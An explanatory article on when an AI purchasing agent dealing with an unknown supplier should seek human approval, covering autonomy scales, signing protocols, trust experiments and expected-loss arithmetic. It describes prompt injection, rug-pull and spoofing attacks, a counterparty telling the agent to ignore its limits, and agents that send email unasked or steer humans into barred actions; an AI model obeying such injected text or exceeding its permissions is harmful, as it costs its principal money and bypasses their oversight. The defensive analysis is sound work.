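# Lowering an AI agent's autonomy when it deals with an unverified counterparty

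## What does it mean for an agent to lower its autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as paying a bill, sending a message or deleting a file. Its users can let it act alone or require it to ask a human before some or all actions. Lowering an agent's autonomy means making it ask more often. One proposal for using agents safely is that an agent should need human approval for more of its actions when it deals with a person, firm or other agent whose identity and intentions it cannot confirm.

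Suppose a small print shop uses an agent to buy its supplies. The agent keeps track of paper, ink and packaging, compares prices from the shop's regular suppliers, and places orders without anyone at the shop checking them first. Then the agent of a supplier the shop has never dealt with offers paper at a fifth below the usual price and asks for a $600 deposit and a delivery address.

Everything in the message is normal. Suppliers do ask new customers for deposits, and they need an address to deliver paper. An honest firm looking for customers and a fraudster with no paper could both send this exact message.

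The print shop is the purchasing agent's *principal*, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and takes instructions from. The new supplier is the *counterparty*, the other side of the deal, and neither it nor its agent has authority to instruct the purchasing agent. The supplier is an *unverified counterparty* until the purchasing agent has confirmed who it is, whether its agent may speak for it, and whether it can and will deliver. If the purchasing agent stops to ask the shop's owner whether to pay the $600, that question is an *approval prompt*, a request that a human allow or refuse one proposed action before it happens. The owner who answers it is the *reviewer*. (In a larger company, the reviewer might be an employee who answers prompts from dozens of agents.) The condition that made the agent stop, in this case that the supplier is new, is the *trigger*. A *downgrade* is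 a temporary cut in what the agent may do without approval.

Ordinary users now have agents that could encounter unverified counterparties. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

### A scale of autonomy

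*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent operates, by design, without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent that runs calculations unwatched in the background all day has high autonomy. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends on the agent's tools. If the print shop cuts off the purchasing agent's access to the bank account, it reduces the agent's agency. Leaving the access in place but requiring the owner's consent to each payment reduces its autonomy instead.

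Their scale has five levels, and each takes its name from the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work divides | The purchasing agent and the new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The owner reads the offer and looks up the supplier; the agent summarises the message or drafts a reply when the owner wants one |
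| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both do the work; the user can take over at any time | The agent compares the price with past orders while the owner phones the supplier; the owner can rewrite the agent's reply |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and direction | The agent proposes moving part of the paper order and asks whether the shop cares more about price or about sure delivery |
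| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except where it is stuck or an action is consequential | The agent negotiates, prepares the order and asks for a yes or no to the deposit |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent weighs the offer, pays the deposit and sends the address; the owner can read about it |

At Level 3, the user is a consultant whom the agent asks open questions while the plan can still change, whereas at Level 4 the user is an approver who is asked only to consent to a decision the agent has already worked out. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes a Level 4 example, in which the agent notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

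The print shop's agent orders supplies alone, but it is at level 4 in this scheme because it can stop and ask the owner about a deposit. The user of a level 5 agent cannot give input or change its course except by switching it off. The print shop's agent has a very short list of matters that need approval, and a downgrade will often lengthen that list without changing the agent's level. A larger downgrade would move the agent to level 3, where it brings the offer to the owner before negotiating.

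An agent's level of autonomy alone is also a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues judge an agent that can earn money by itself to be about as risky as one that needs only a simple approval from its user to do so. They leave open how to keep users from approving requests without checking them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

Other scales use some of the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, presents several of them. In one, the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, where it gives substantial help but only when a human asks for it, whereas in Feng's scale the human is the consultant, at level 3.

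### Where the idea comes from

Engineers divided control between people and machines long before language models existed. The Sperry Corporation built the first gyroscopic autopilot in 1912. It kept an aircraft straight and level on a compass course without the pilot's constant attention. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces graded scales of automation to Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined that work, and the familiar levels of driving automation are a similar scale. For agents, the framework adopts Feng's five levels.

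Researchers use the term *adjustable autonomy* for systems that shift control between machine and human while they run. Around 2000, a group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave its members personal software agents much like today's assistants. The agents, called Friday, rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found presenters. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes more than six months of use, in which the agents made many thousands of decisions about when to act and when to pass a matter to a human. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions by weighing the value of their uncertain outcomes. The agents often had to transfer control more than once, for instance because the user did not respond. The print shop will have the same problem if the supplier's offer arrives at night and expires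 by morning.

Much of this older work adjusted autonomy to the task or to the human in charge. For example, *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) mentions a model in which the machine chooses its level of autonomy based on what it infers about its user's expertise. An unverified counterparty is harder to adjust to because it may have a stake in the result. A dishonest supplier will write its message to keep the purchasing agent at its usual level of autonomy.

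### What a downgrade changes

The most obvious way to lower an agent's autonomy is to require approval for more of its actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes settings that let users mark each action as always allowed, in need of approval, or blocked. A user can let the company's Claude models read a calendar freely, for example, but make them ask before sending an invitation. At the print shop, a downgrade could require approval before the agent pays this supplier a deposit or sends it the shop's address, while orders to the regular suppliers go on as before. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the time of GPT-4, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues gave the usual reason for requiring approval, which is that some decisions, such as a large and irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is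 even a small chance of error. They also argued that an agent should never take certain actions at all, and suggested the control of weapons as one.

The agent can still freely take any action that is not on the list, and those actions can do harm too. Shavit and colleagues describe how an agent that is allowed to send email could use it to persuade a human to take an action the agent is barred from taking. The purchasing agent could do something similar by accident if it cannot pay the deposit itself and forwards the supplier's request to the shop's bookkeeper as an invoice due. So a downgrade can also tighten the limits on actions that are not on the list. The agent might still be allowed to order samples from the new supplier, but only up to $50, and to answer the supplier's messages, but without attachments and without copying in anyone else.

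A downgrade also needs an end condition, which can be a date, the close of the dealing, a decision by the owner, or evidence about who the supplier is. Shavit and colleagues proposed that agents could periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them, so an agent stays idle if nobody acts. If a downgrade instead lapses by itself, the agent regains its autonomy without any review, and a fraudster can wait for that. If the print shop restores full autonomy after one good delivery, the fraudster need only deliver one cheap box of paper before asking for the large deposit.

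OpenAI's payment system for Dots starts at the cautious end of these settings. Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that at the system's November launch, the user reviews the items and the total, selects the card and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) confirms that every purchase requires a security check. OpenAI expects that users will eventually be able to delegate purchases entirely, within "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods" (quoted in Steele, 2026). A user who had delegated purchases could still lower the agent's autonomy for one unfamiliar seller by restoring the approval step or cutting the spending limit.

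Either the model or the software around it can lower an agent's autonomy. Anthropic distinguishes the model from the "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails it operates under. The company trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and it found that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A harness could instead hold back every payment to a new payee, regardless of how the model judged the offer. This choice matters somewhat with an unverified counterparty because the counterparty writes part of what the model reads. Anthropic warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in content that an agent processes. If such instructions can get a model to make a payment, they can presumably also stop it from checking with the user first.

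### The four outcomes of a check

Any downgrade puts a check between a proposed action and its execution. The check can stop a harmful action, let a harmful action through, let a harmless action through, or stop a harmless one, which is a *false alarm*. Suppose a company runs purchasing agents for many small shops, and in one month these agents receive 1,000 offers from new suppliers, ten of which are fraudulent. These numbers are made up for easy arithmetic.

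| | Check stops the offer | Check lets the offer through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 (harmful stopped) | 2 (harmful missed) | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 (harmless stopped: false alarms) | 891 (harmless passed) | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all offers that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful offers that the check stops, 8 in 10, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless offers that it stops, 99 in 990, or 10%. People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of stopped offers that are harmless, which is 99 in 107, or about 93%. Only about one in 13 of the offers the check stops is harmful, even though it stops just one harmless offer in ten.

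Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much without the other. A rule that refuses every new supplier detects 100% of frauds, but it also has a false alarm rate of 100% and keeps the shop from switching to cheaper paper. The two errors also have different consequences. A missed fraud costs the print shop its $600, and perhaps more if the fraudster was after the address, while a false alarm takes a minute of the owner's time, or loses the discount if the offer lapses in the meantime.

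When a check consists of a trigger and a reviewer, each has its own detection rate, calculated only from the harmful actions that reach it. If the trigger sends eight of the ten frauds to the reviewer and the reviewer refuses six of those eight, the trigger's rate is 80% and the reviewer's is 75%, but together they stop only 60% of the frauds. Even a perfect reviewer could stop at most 80%, because the trigger doesn't send it the other two frauds.

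Unlike the other two rates, the base rate depends on whom the agent is dealing with, not on the check. Among orders to firms that the print shop has used for years, perhaps one in 10,000 involves a fraud. A check that still caught 80% of frauds and flagged 10% of honest orders would then raise about 1,250 false alarms for each fraud it stopped, against about 12 for the offers from strangers in the table. This difference justifies asking more often about unverified counterparties, but only to the extent that they really are more dangerous than the parties an agent already knows.

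## What can an agent find out about the other party?

An agent may not know who a counterparty is, whom that party acts for and with what authority, what it intends, or how reliable it is. Evidence that answers one of these questions often does little to answer the others.

In the running example, the print shop's purchasing agent might find the new supplier, Norfield Paper, in the company register and confirm that the offer came from Norfield's own systems. The shop would then know who it is dealing with, but not whether the agent that wrote the offer had the authority to make it. Norfield may have set that agent up only to answer questions about stock, and the agent may have made up the discount. Even if Norfield's sales manager confirms the discount, the firm could be collecting deposits for paper it never plans to send. An honest Norfield could still deliver three weeks late or send paper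 that jams the shop's printers.

A party can also be reliable but unidentified. A seller on an online marketplace may have filled forty orders under a nickname without a complaint, which gives buyers good evidence that the seller delivers, even though they don't know who the seller is. If a thief then takes over the account, buyers can't use those orders to predict whether the next one will arrive. A good record helps buyers only if they can tell that the party making the offer is the one that earned it.

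Cryptography can help an agent check who sent a message and who authorised it, because both are already facts when the message arrives. But no signature can prove in advance that Norfield will ship the paper after the shop has paid. The purchasing agent has to estimate how likely that is from Norfield's past conduct and incentives, for example whether it would accept payment on delivery.

### Proving identity with a signature

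Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help online shops tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Websites used to sort automated visitors by their network address and the software name they reported, but visitors can fake both, as Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*. Lohe and Allen work at Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic and worked with Visa on the protocol.

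A merchant uses the protocol to check a buyer's agent. In the running example, Norfield could use it to check the print shop's purchasing agent, but the print shop could not use it to check Norfield. The same kind of signature could also identify a seller.

The protocol relies on a pair of keys, long numbers that a computer generates together. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a message. The public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. Visa built the protocol on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests, which are the messages a browser or agent sends to ask a website for a page or to submit an order.

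1. The agent's developer registers the agent, and its public key goes into a directory that Visa hosts. Visa also vets the companies behind the agents. Lobo (2025), in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce*, calls this process "Know Your Agent".
2. When the agent visits a shop's website, its software signs the request. The signature covers the shop's web address, the page requested, the times at which the signature was created and expires, an identifier for the key, a value that the agent uses only once, and a tag that marks the visit as browsing or paying. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature expires after an hour.
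3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, reads the key identifier and fetches the matching public key from the directory, unless it already has a copy.
4. Cloudflare checks that the signature has not expired, that the single-use value is new, and that the tag is valid. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature against it with the public key. If someone has changed the web address or the page, the rebuilt text will differ from what the agent signed and the test will fail.

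The expiry time and the single-use value prevent an attacker from resending a recorded genuine request. The signature also covers the shop's address, so a dishonest shop cannot forward the agent's request to a different shop as if the agent had gone there.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a request that passes the check as authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. A valid signature supports the first two claims, because it shows that someone with the registered private key signed the request and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. In Lohe and Allen's browsing example, the signature would not reveal a change to the unsigned parts. The claim that the source is trustworthy depends on how well Visa vetted the company.

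The protocol also helps establish authority, because its signatures let a shop recognise the customer behind an agent and take payment. It cannot establish intention, because the tag shows only whether the agent declares that it has come to browse or to pay. An agent whose owner plans to dispute the charge dishonestly would have the same tag as any other agent that has come to pay. Visa's *From bot to buyer* presents the protocol as a way to learn which agent is visiting, which consumer is behind it and whether it can complete the transaction.

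### Signed mandates and signed agent descriptions

A shop can know whose agent it is dealing with and still not know whether the customer wanted this particular purchase. AP2, an open protocol for payments by agents, addresses this with *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price. The user then approves it on a screen run by ordinary software, not a language model. Their approval produces one mandate for the merchant and another for the companies that handle the payment. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the checkout that would change if anyone altered the goods or the price, so an agent can't use a mandate for $80 of paper to pay a $600 deposit.

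Users who will be away can sign a set of limits instead. AP2 gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The limits include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them, and the specification recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. The agent then signs the final purchase, and the merchant checks it against the limits. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm. In that case the counterparty, rather than the agent or its software, triggers the approval prompt.

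Mandates mainly protect merchants and payment companies from an agent that exceeds its authority. The specification treats any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to carry out every check. The print shop would gain less from mandates. A checkout signed by Norfield would be evidence that Norfield offered this paper at this price, which would help in a dispute over the $600, but it would not make Norfield deliver. AP2 was also immature in early 2026, when *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in agent commerce, found no widely adopted reference implementation of it.

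Signed agent descriptions are closer to what the print shop needs, because they concern the agent on the other side. They are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents from different makers use to exchange messages and tasks. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), the first stable version came out in March 2026, and signed descriptions were among the year's additions. An A2A agent that offers services publishes an "agent card" with its name, provider, skills and the address where other agents can reach it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing the card optional. It states that a signature lets other agents verify that nobody has tampered with the card and that it comes from the provider it names.

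Ghumare (2026) is more cautious in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, writing that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity, and that a developer must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The specification lets the checking agent fetch the public key from a web address supplied with the signature. A fraudster who controls a website in Norfield's name could therefore have a card with a valid signature. Visa avoids this problem by controlling which keys enter its directory, but Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry of agents, so the print shop would have to find a list it trusts or keep its own.

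### When a verified party is still a risk

A fraudster can register a real company, obtain a key and sign every message correctly. The signature may still help the print shop or the police find someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make the deposit any safer when the shop pays it.

An agent that is useful at first can also turn harmful later. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) describes the "rug pull", in which an attacker offers a useful agent, waits for users to approve it, and then uses an update to change what it does. The paper suggests approving one specific version and checking each new version before allowing it. It adds that such checks cannot prove an agent safe, so users also need to watch what it does while it runs.

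Attackers can hijack an agent without its owner's knowledge, for instance through the prompt injection described earlier. If the agent's software signs whatever the agent sends, the hijacked agent's messages will carry valid signatures. Budzyn and colleagues warn that an agent can be fully compromised while the usual measures of a system's health look normal. They propose credentials that last for only one task and monitoring that can revoke them, but their paper combines a survey with this design and does not test it. A dangerous request to the print shop could therefore come from a supplier it has used for years, and a trigger that responded only to unknown names would miss it.

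Names can be misleading. Budzyn and colleagues list attacks that use a misspelling of a trusted name or a different name with a similar meaning. A language model that chooses among agents by reading their names and descriptions may treat the imitation as equivalent to the original, or even rank it higher. A program that compares keys would not make this mistake, as long as someone had recorded the right key beforehand.

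One person can also operate under many identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A computer can generate a new pair of keys almost instantly and for free, so a fraudster who has ruined one name can return under another, or create several fake firms that vouch for each other. When new identities are free, the absence of complaints about Norfield is weak evidence that it is honest, because it may have existed for only a week. A registry helps if joining it is slow or expensive, although honest newcomers then face the same delay or expense.

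An agent may also trust a well-known name too much. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that delegated work to four helper agents. In each task, one helper had a goal that could lead to harm, while the other three served the user. The researchers could change a helper's displayed label, such as its model family, without changing the underlying model. Their benchmark has 1,890 tasks and produced 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of model and harness.

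When the researchers swapped the family labels, the delegating agent obtained the risky helper's response nearly three times as often. A second opinion often failed to correct this kind of mistake. When another helper contradicted the risky one, the delegating agent still acted on the risky response 72% of the time on average (48% to 100% across the 16 combinations). Even when the agent had to consult all four helpers, a safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. Of the three defences the researchers tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Requiring verification before action helped only when the harness passed enough evidence back to the delegating agent.

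These helpers were on the agent's own team, and their labels named AI models, so the percentages don't apply directly to a purchasing agent that reads a familiar company name. They are still some reason not to let a model decide by itself how much to trust a name. Ordinary software could confirm that the name matches a known key and then apply the limit the owner has set for that supplier.

### How models learn whom to trust

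An agent can learn how reliable a counterparty is by checking its work and remembering the results. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested whether language models check a partner's work less when the partner has been reliable, and what they do after the partner fails.

Chen's experiment is a game in which four agents must escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent starts knowing only its own puzzle. It can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. Each agent has four coins. In every round it can pass, pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If no agent volunteers, one is eliminated at random. An agent that escapes scores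 the coins it has left, and an agent that dies scores nothing.

Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could choose the games in which it would be wrong. The other three never saw its mistakes directly and had to infer them from conflicting endorsements, or from the death of an agent that had volunteered a wrong password. Because a check cost a coin and an unchecked answer could be fatal, Chen treated a decision not to check as a sign of trust.

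Some models check a lot no matter who their partner is. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally during a game but carried nothing over to the next, so the scripted partner was always a stranger to it. The table gives the average number of checks per game by the three agents together. The percentages are calculated from Chen's unrounded figures.

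| Model | No memory of partner | Partner always right | Change | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 5.2 |

Four models cut their checking by about 60 to 85% when the partner was always right. GPT-5.4-mini made a smaller cut, and the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The models without memory are the closest match to a first meeting with an unverified counterparty, and their averages ranged from 1.9 to 6.2 checks per game. If the print shop lets the model decide how carefully to check a new supplier, how much checking gets done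 may depend heavily on which model the shop uses.

The effect of a single mistake in the first game varied by model. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than they did with a stranger but more than with a reliable partner. Ten correct games after the mistake did not reduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's checking. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a partner that had never failed. In another version of the experiment, the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two. Checking rose again, from 1.3 to 2.5 per game for Opus and from 2.2 to 2.9 for Sonnet.

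The models also differed in which partners they checked. After a partner made one early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that partner, up from 7% at baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes. A purchasing agent that behaved like Opus and Sonnet might respond to one bad delivery from Norfield by checking the shop's regular suppliers as well.

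When the scripted partner, D, made two mistakes close together, the models focused their checks on it for longer than when the mistakes were far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after mistakes in the first and second games, but only 24% after mistakes in the first and fifth. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases. Chen gives full figures only for these two models. The paper's explanation is that a model carries its memory forward as a short summary, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable", while two separate failures rarely lead to such a firm conclusion.

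Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that checked most, came last in all six scenarios, with average scores between 0.69 and 1.17 coins. GPT-5.1 came first in all six, with 2.60 to 3.80. In the scenarios where the partner sometimes failed, Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 and survived 84% of the time. In 99% of Flash's deaths, nobody volunteered and the game eliminated an agent at random. Wrong passwords caused the other 1%.

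Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. The game supports this only for cases where delay is harmful, because it penalizes every round without a decision. It also can't show that checking caused the indecision, since a weaker model may be worse at both judging partners and committing to an answer. The print shop loses only a discount if it lets Norfield's offer lapse, so its agent can reasonably check more than Chen's players could.

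The experiment had only five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failure. The puzzles used one- and two-digit arithmetic, and newer models have replaced the ones Chen tested. The scripted partner had nothing to gain from being trusted, whereas a dishonest supplier can choose when to fail.

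## When should doubt about the other party send an action to a human?

An approval prompt costs the reviewer some time whenever the agent raises one, but it prevents a loss only when the action is harmful and the reviewer refuses it. Whether a prompt is worth its cost depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is harmful, given what the agent knows about the counterparty and the request;
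- *L*, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead;
- *d*, the reviewer's detection rate;
- *c*, the cost of asking, which includes the reviewer's time and any delay.

If an agent acts without asking, its principal loses *L* with probability *p*, so the average loss is *p* × *L*. If the agent asks first, the reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful actions and the rest still go ahead. The average loss falls to (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*, but the principal also pays *c* for every prompt. Asking therefore prevents an average loss of *d* × *p* × *L*, and it pays when

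*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

The principle that a program should weigh the expected downsides of acting against those of deferring to its user is older than today's agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) credits it to Horvitz's work on interfaces that people and programs control jointly.

### A worked example

Suppose Norfield Paper, the supplier the print shop has never dealt with, now offers a year's supply of envelopes for $4,000. This is $400 less than the shop's regular supplier charges, but Norfield wants a $2,000 deposit. The numbers in this example are fictional. Among unknown suppliers that ask for a deposit like this, 2% are frauds who keep the money. The shop's owner catches 80% of the frauds that reach her, and each prompt takes $5 of her time.

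Asking her about Norfield prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $32, far more than the $5 cost of asking. If a supplier that the shop knows well asks for the same deposit, the chance of fraud might be 0.1%. Asking would then prevent an average loss of only $1.60, so the agent should pay without asking.

A less careful owner changes the result for Norfield too. If she catches only 13.6% of frauds, asking prevents $5.44, barely more than it costs. If she catches 5%, it prevents $2 and no longer pays, although Norfield is exactly as risky as before. (The section on reviewers who approve nearly everything explains where these two detection rates come from.)

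With the careful owner, the shop doesn't need to know *p* precisely. Asking about a $2,000 deposit is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.3%. The true figure for unknown suppliers could be 1% or 10%, and the agent should ask the owner in either case. With the owner who catches 13.6%, the threshold rises to about 1.8%, which is so close to the assumed 2% that a small error in the estimate could reverse the decision.

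Averages can also mislead when one loss would be ruinous. A shop that would have to close if it lost $2,000 should count that loss as more than $2,000. This is one way to understand the advice from Shavit and colleagues to require approval for large, irreversible transactions even when an error is unlikely.

### Good deals that the reviewer refuses

The basic rule leaves out the honest offers that the owner turns down. Let *f* be her false alarm rate and *G* the value of a good deal. Asking now pays when

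*d* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *G*.

The shop loses $400 if the owner wrongly refuses the envelopes. If she refuses 5% of honest offers, these mistakes cost an average of 0.05 × 0.98 × $400 = $19.60 per prompt. After accounting for the cost of her time, this reduces the benefit of asking about Norfield from $27 to $7.40. If she refuses 10% of honest offers, asking costs the shop $12.20 more than it saves.

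So wrong refusals can matter more than the owner's time. This example has 49 honest suppliers for every fraud, so even a low false alarm rate affects many good deals. Ignoring the $5, the owner must be nearly ten times as likely to refuse a fraudulent offer as an honest one for her review to make the shop money. If she refused one offer in twenty at random, she would catch 5% of the frauds, but the shop would be better off if the agent never asked her.

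If an offer expires before the owner answers, the effect is the same as refusing it. She can make this less likely by having the agent ask Norfield to hold the price until morning. An honest supplier will often agree, and the shop loses nothing if the delay makes a fraudster give up.

### Which actions should need approval?

The rule multiplies the chance of harm by the size of the loss, so doubt about a counterparty matters little when an action can do little damage. The next table applies the basic rule to several actions the purchasing agent might take. It still assumes a careful owner and a $5 cost, and it leaves out wrong refusals. The losses are again fictional.

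| Action | Loss if harmful | Loss prevented by asking, unknown supplier (2%) | Loss prevented by asking, known supplier (0.1%) | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a price list | $0 | $0 | $0 | Never |
| Buy samples | $50 | $0.80 | $0.04 | Never |
| Pay a small deposit | $600 | $9.60 | $0.48 | Only if the supplier is unknown |
| Pay a large deposit | $2,000 | $32.00 | $1.60 | Only if the supplier is unknown |
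| Send the shop's customer list | $10,000 | $160.00 | $8.00 | Always |

Doubt about the supplier changes whether the agent should ask the owner only when the possible loss is between about $310 and $6,250. Smaller losses don't justify the $5 cost of asking even if the supplier is a stranger, while larger ones justify it even if the supplier is an old acquaintance. A downgrade for unverified counterparties should therefore add only actions within that range to the list that needs approval. If the agent also had to ask before requesting a price list, the owner would answer more prompts without being any safer.

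Reversibility matters because it reduces the loss. If the shop pays the $2,000 by card and can expect to recover $1,800 of it after a fraud, the loss is $200, and asking a human prevents only $3.20 of expected loss. By contrast, the shop cannot undo disclosing its customer list to a fraudster. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to each other, also recommends stricter safeguards for actions with irreversible effects. It contrasts sending an email to an outsider with drafting one, and deleting a database with flagging an entry in it.

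The chance of harm also depends on the request. A paper supplier has an obvious reason to want a deposit but hardly any honest reason to want the shop's customer list. The 2% in the table is therefore much too low for the last row, and the agent should probably refuse that request without asking the owner.

Security engineers reach a similar conclusion when they look for combinations of a "source", through which an attacker can influence a system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* applies this analysis to agents. A stranger's message is a possible source, and a payment tool is a possible sink. An agent can fairly safely read the message with no tools available, or pay a bill that no outsider has influenced. The danger is that the agent pays because of what the stranger wrote.

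Much practical advice considers only the action, not the counterparty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Under the rule above, this is too broad for payments because it would include a $20 ink cartridge from a shop's regular supplier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is more selective. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps its operator informed about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. A company could account for the counterparty by moving some actions up a tier when the other side is unverified. A $250 order to a regular supplier might need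 no notice, but if the order goes to Norfield, the agent could message the owner in time to cancel it.

### Which actions do people want to approve?

Pochampally and colleagues tested how the amount of control people want over an agent varies with the task. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read files, send email and execute commands. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting and how much they trusted it.

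| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Wish for approval | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 2.40 | 3.80 |

Students wanted the agent to ask for approval much more for the email than for any other task, and the difference was significant. They wanted it least for the task with the highest stakes. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought its text was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have waited for a review.

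The researchers suggest that the students reacted to an irreversible action that reached another person. They add that the email task differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. In the high-stakes task, the agent only identified a file, and the student could check the answer before submitting it. The students may have felt no need for a prompt there because they still had the final decision. They also rated the email task just after the agent had surprised them, which may have raised the score.

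These results support asking about particular actions, but they are only weak evidence about counterparties, because the researchers varied the task and not the reliability of the person on the other side. The results also concern what users want, and a student who wants to see every email before it goes out won't necessarily notice a harmful one.

The students' preferences suggest simple settings, such as always asking before sending an email and never before searching files. Pochampally and colleagues warn that users who face too many detailed settings may allow everything or block everything. The owner of a print shop could avoid this by setting one default for new suppliers and changing it only when she has a reason.

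### Following the other party's instructions

A counterparty can do harm by telling the agent what to do, as well as by taking its money or data. Suppose Norfield's agent writes that the shop's owner has already approved the deposit, or that the shop's agent should ignore its usual limit because the offer ends tonight. Proof that the message came from Norfield would not help, because Norfield has no authority over the shop's agent.

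*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how its Claude models should handle messages from other parties. It recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Everyone else is a "non-principal", such as an AI agent negotiating with Claude on behalf of another person. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but it should not represent that side's interests and need not follow the other agent's instructions. Claude may treat the agent with suspicion once the agent clearly shows ill intent.

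Claude should treat instructions inside emails, documents and search results as information. If Norfield told the purchasing agent that the owner had approved the deposit, the message would be some evidence against Norfield, since an honest supplier would have no way of knowing what the owner had approved. The agent could check its own record of approvals or ask the owner.

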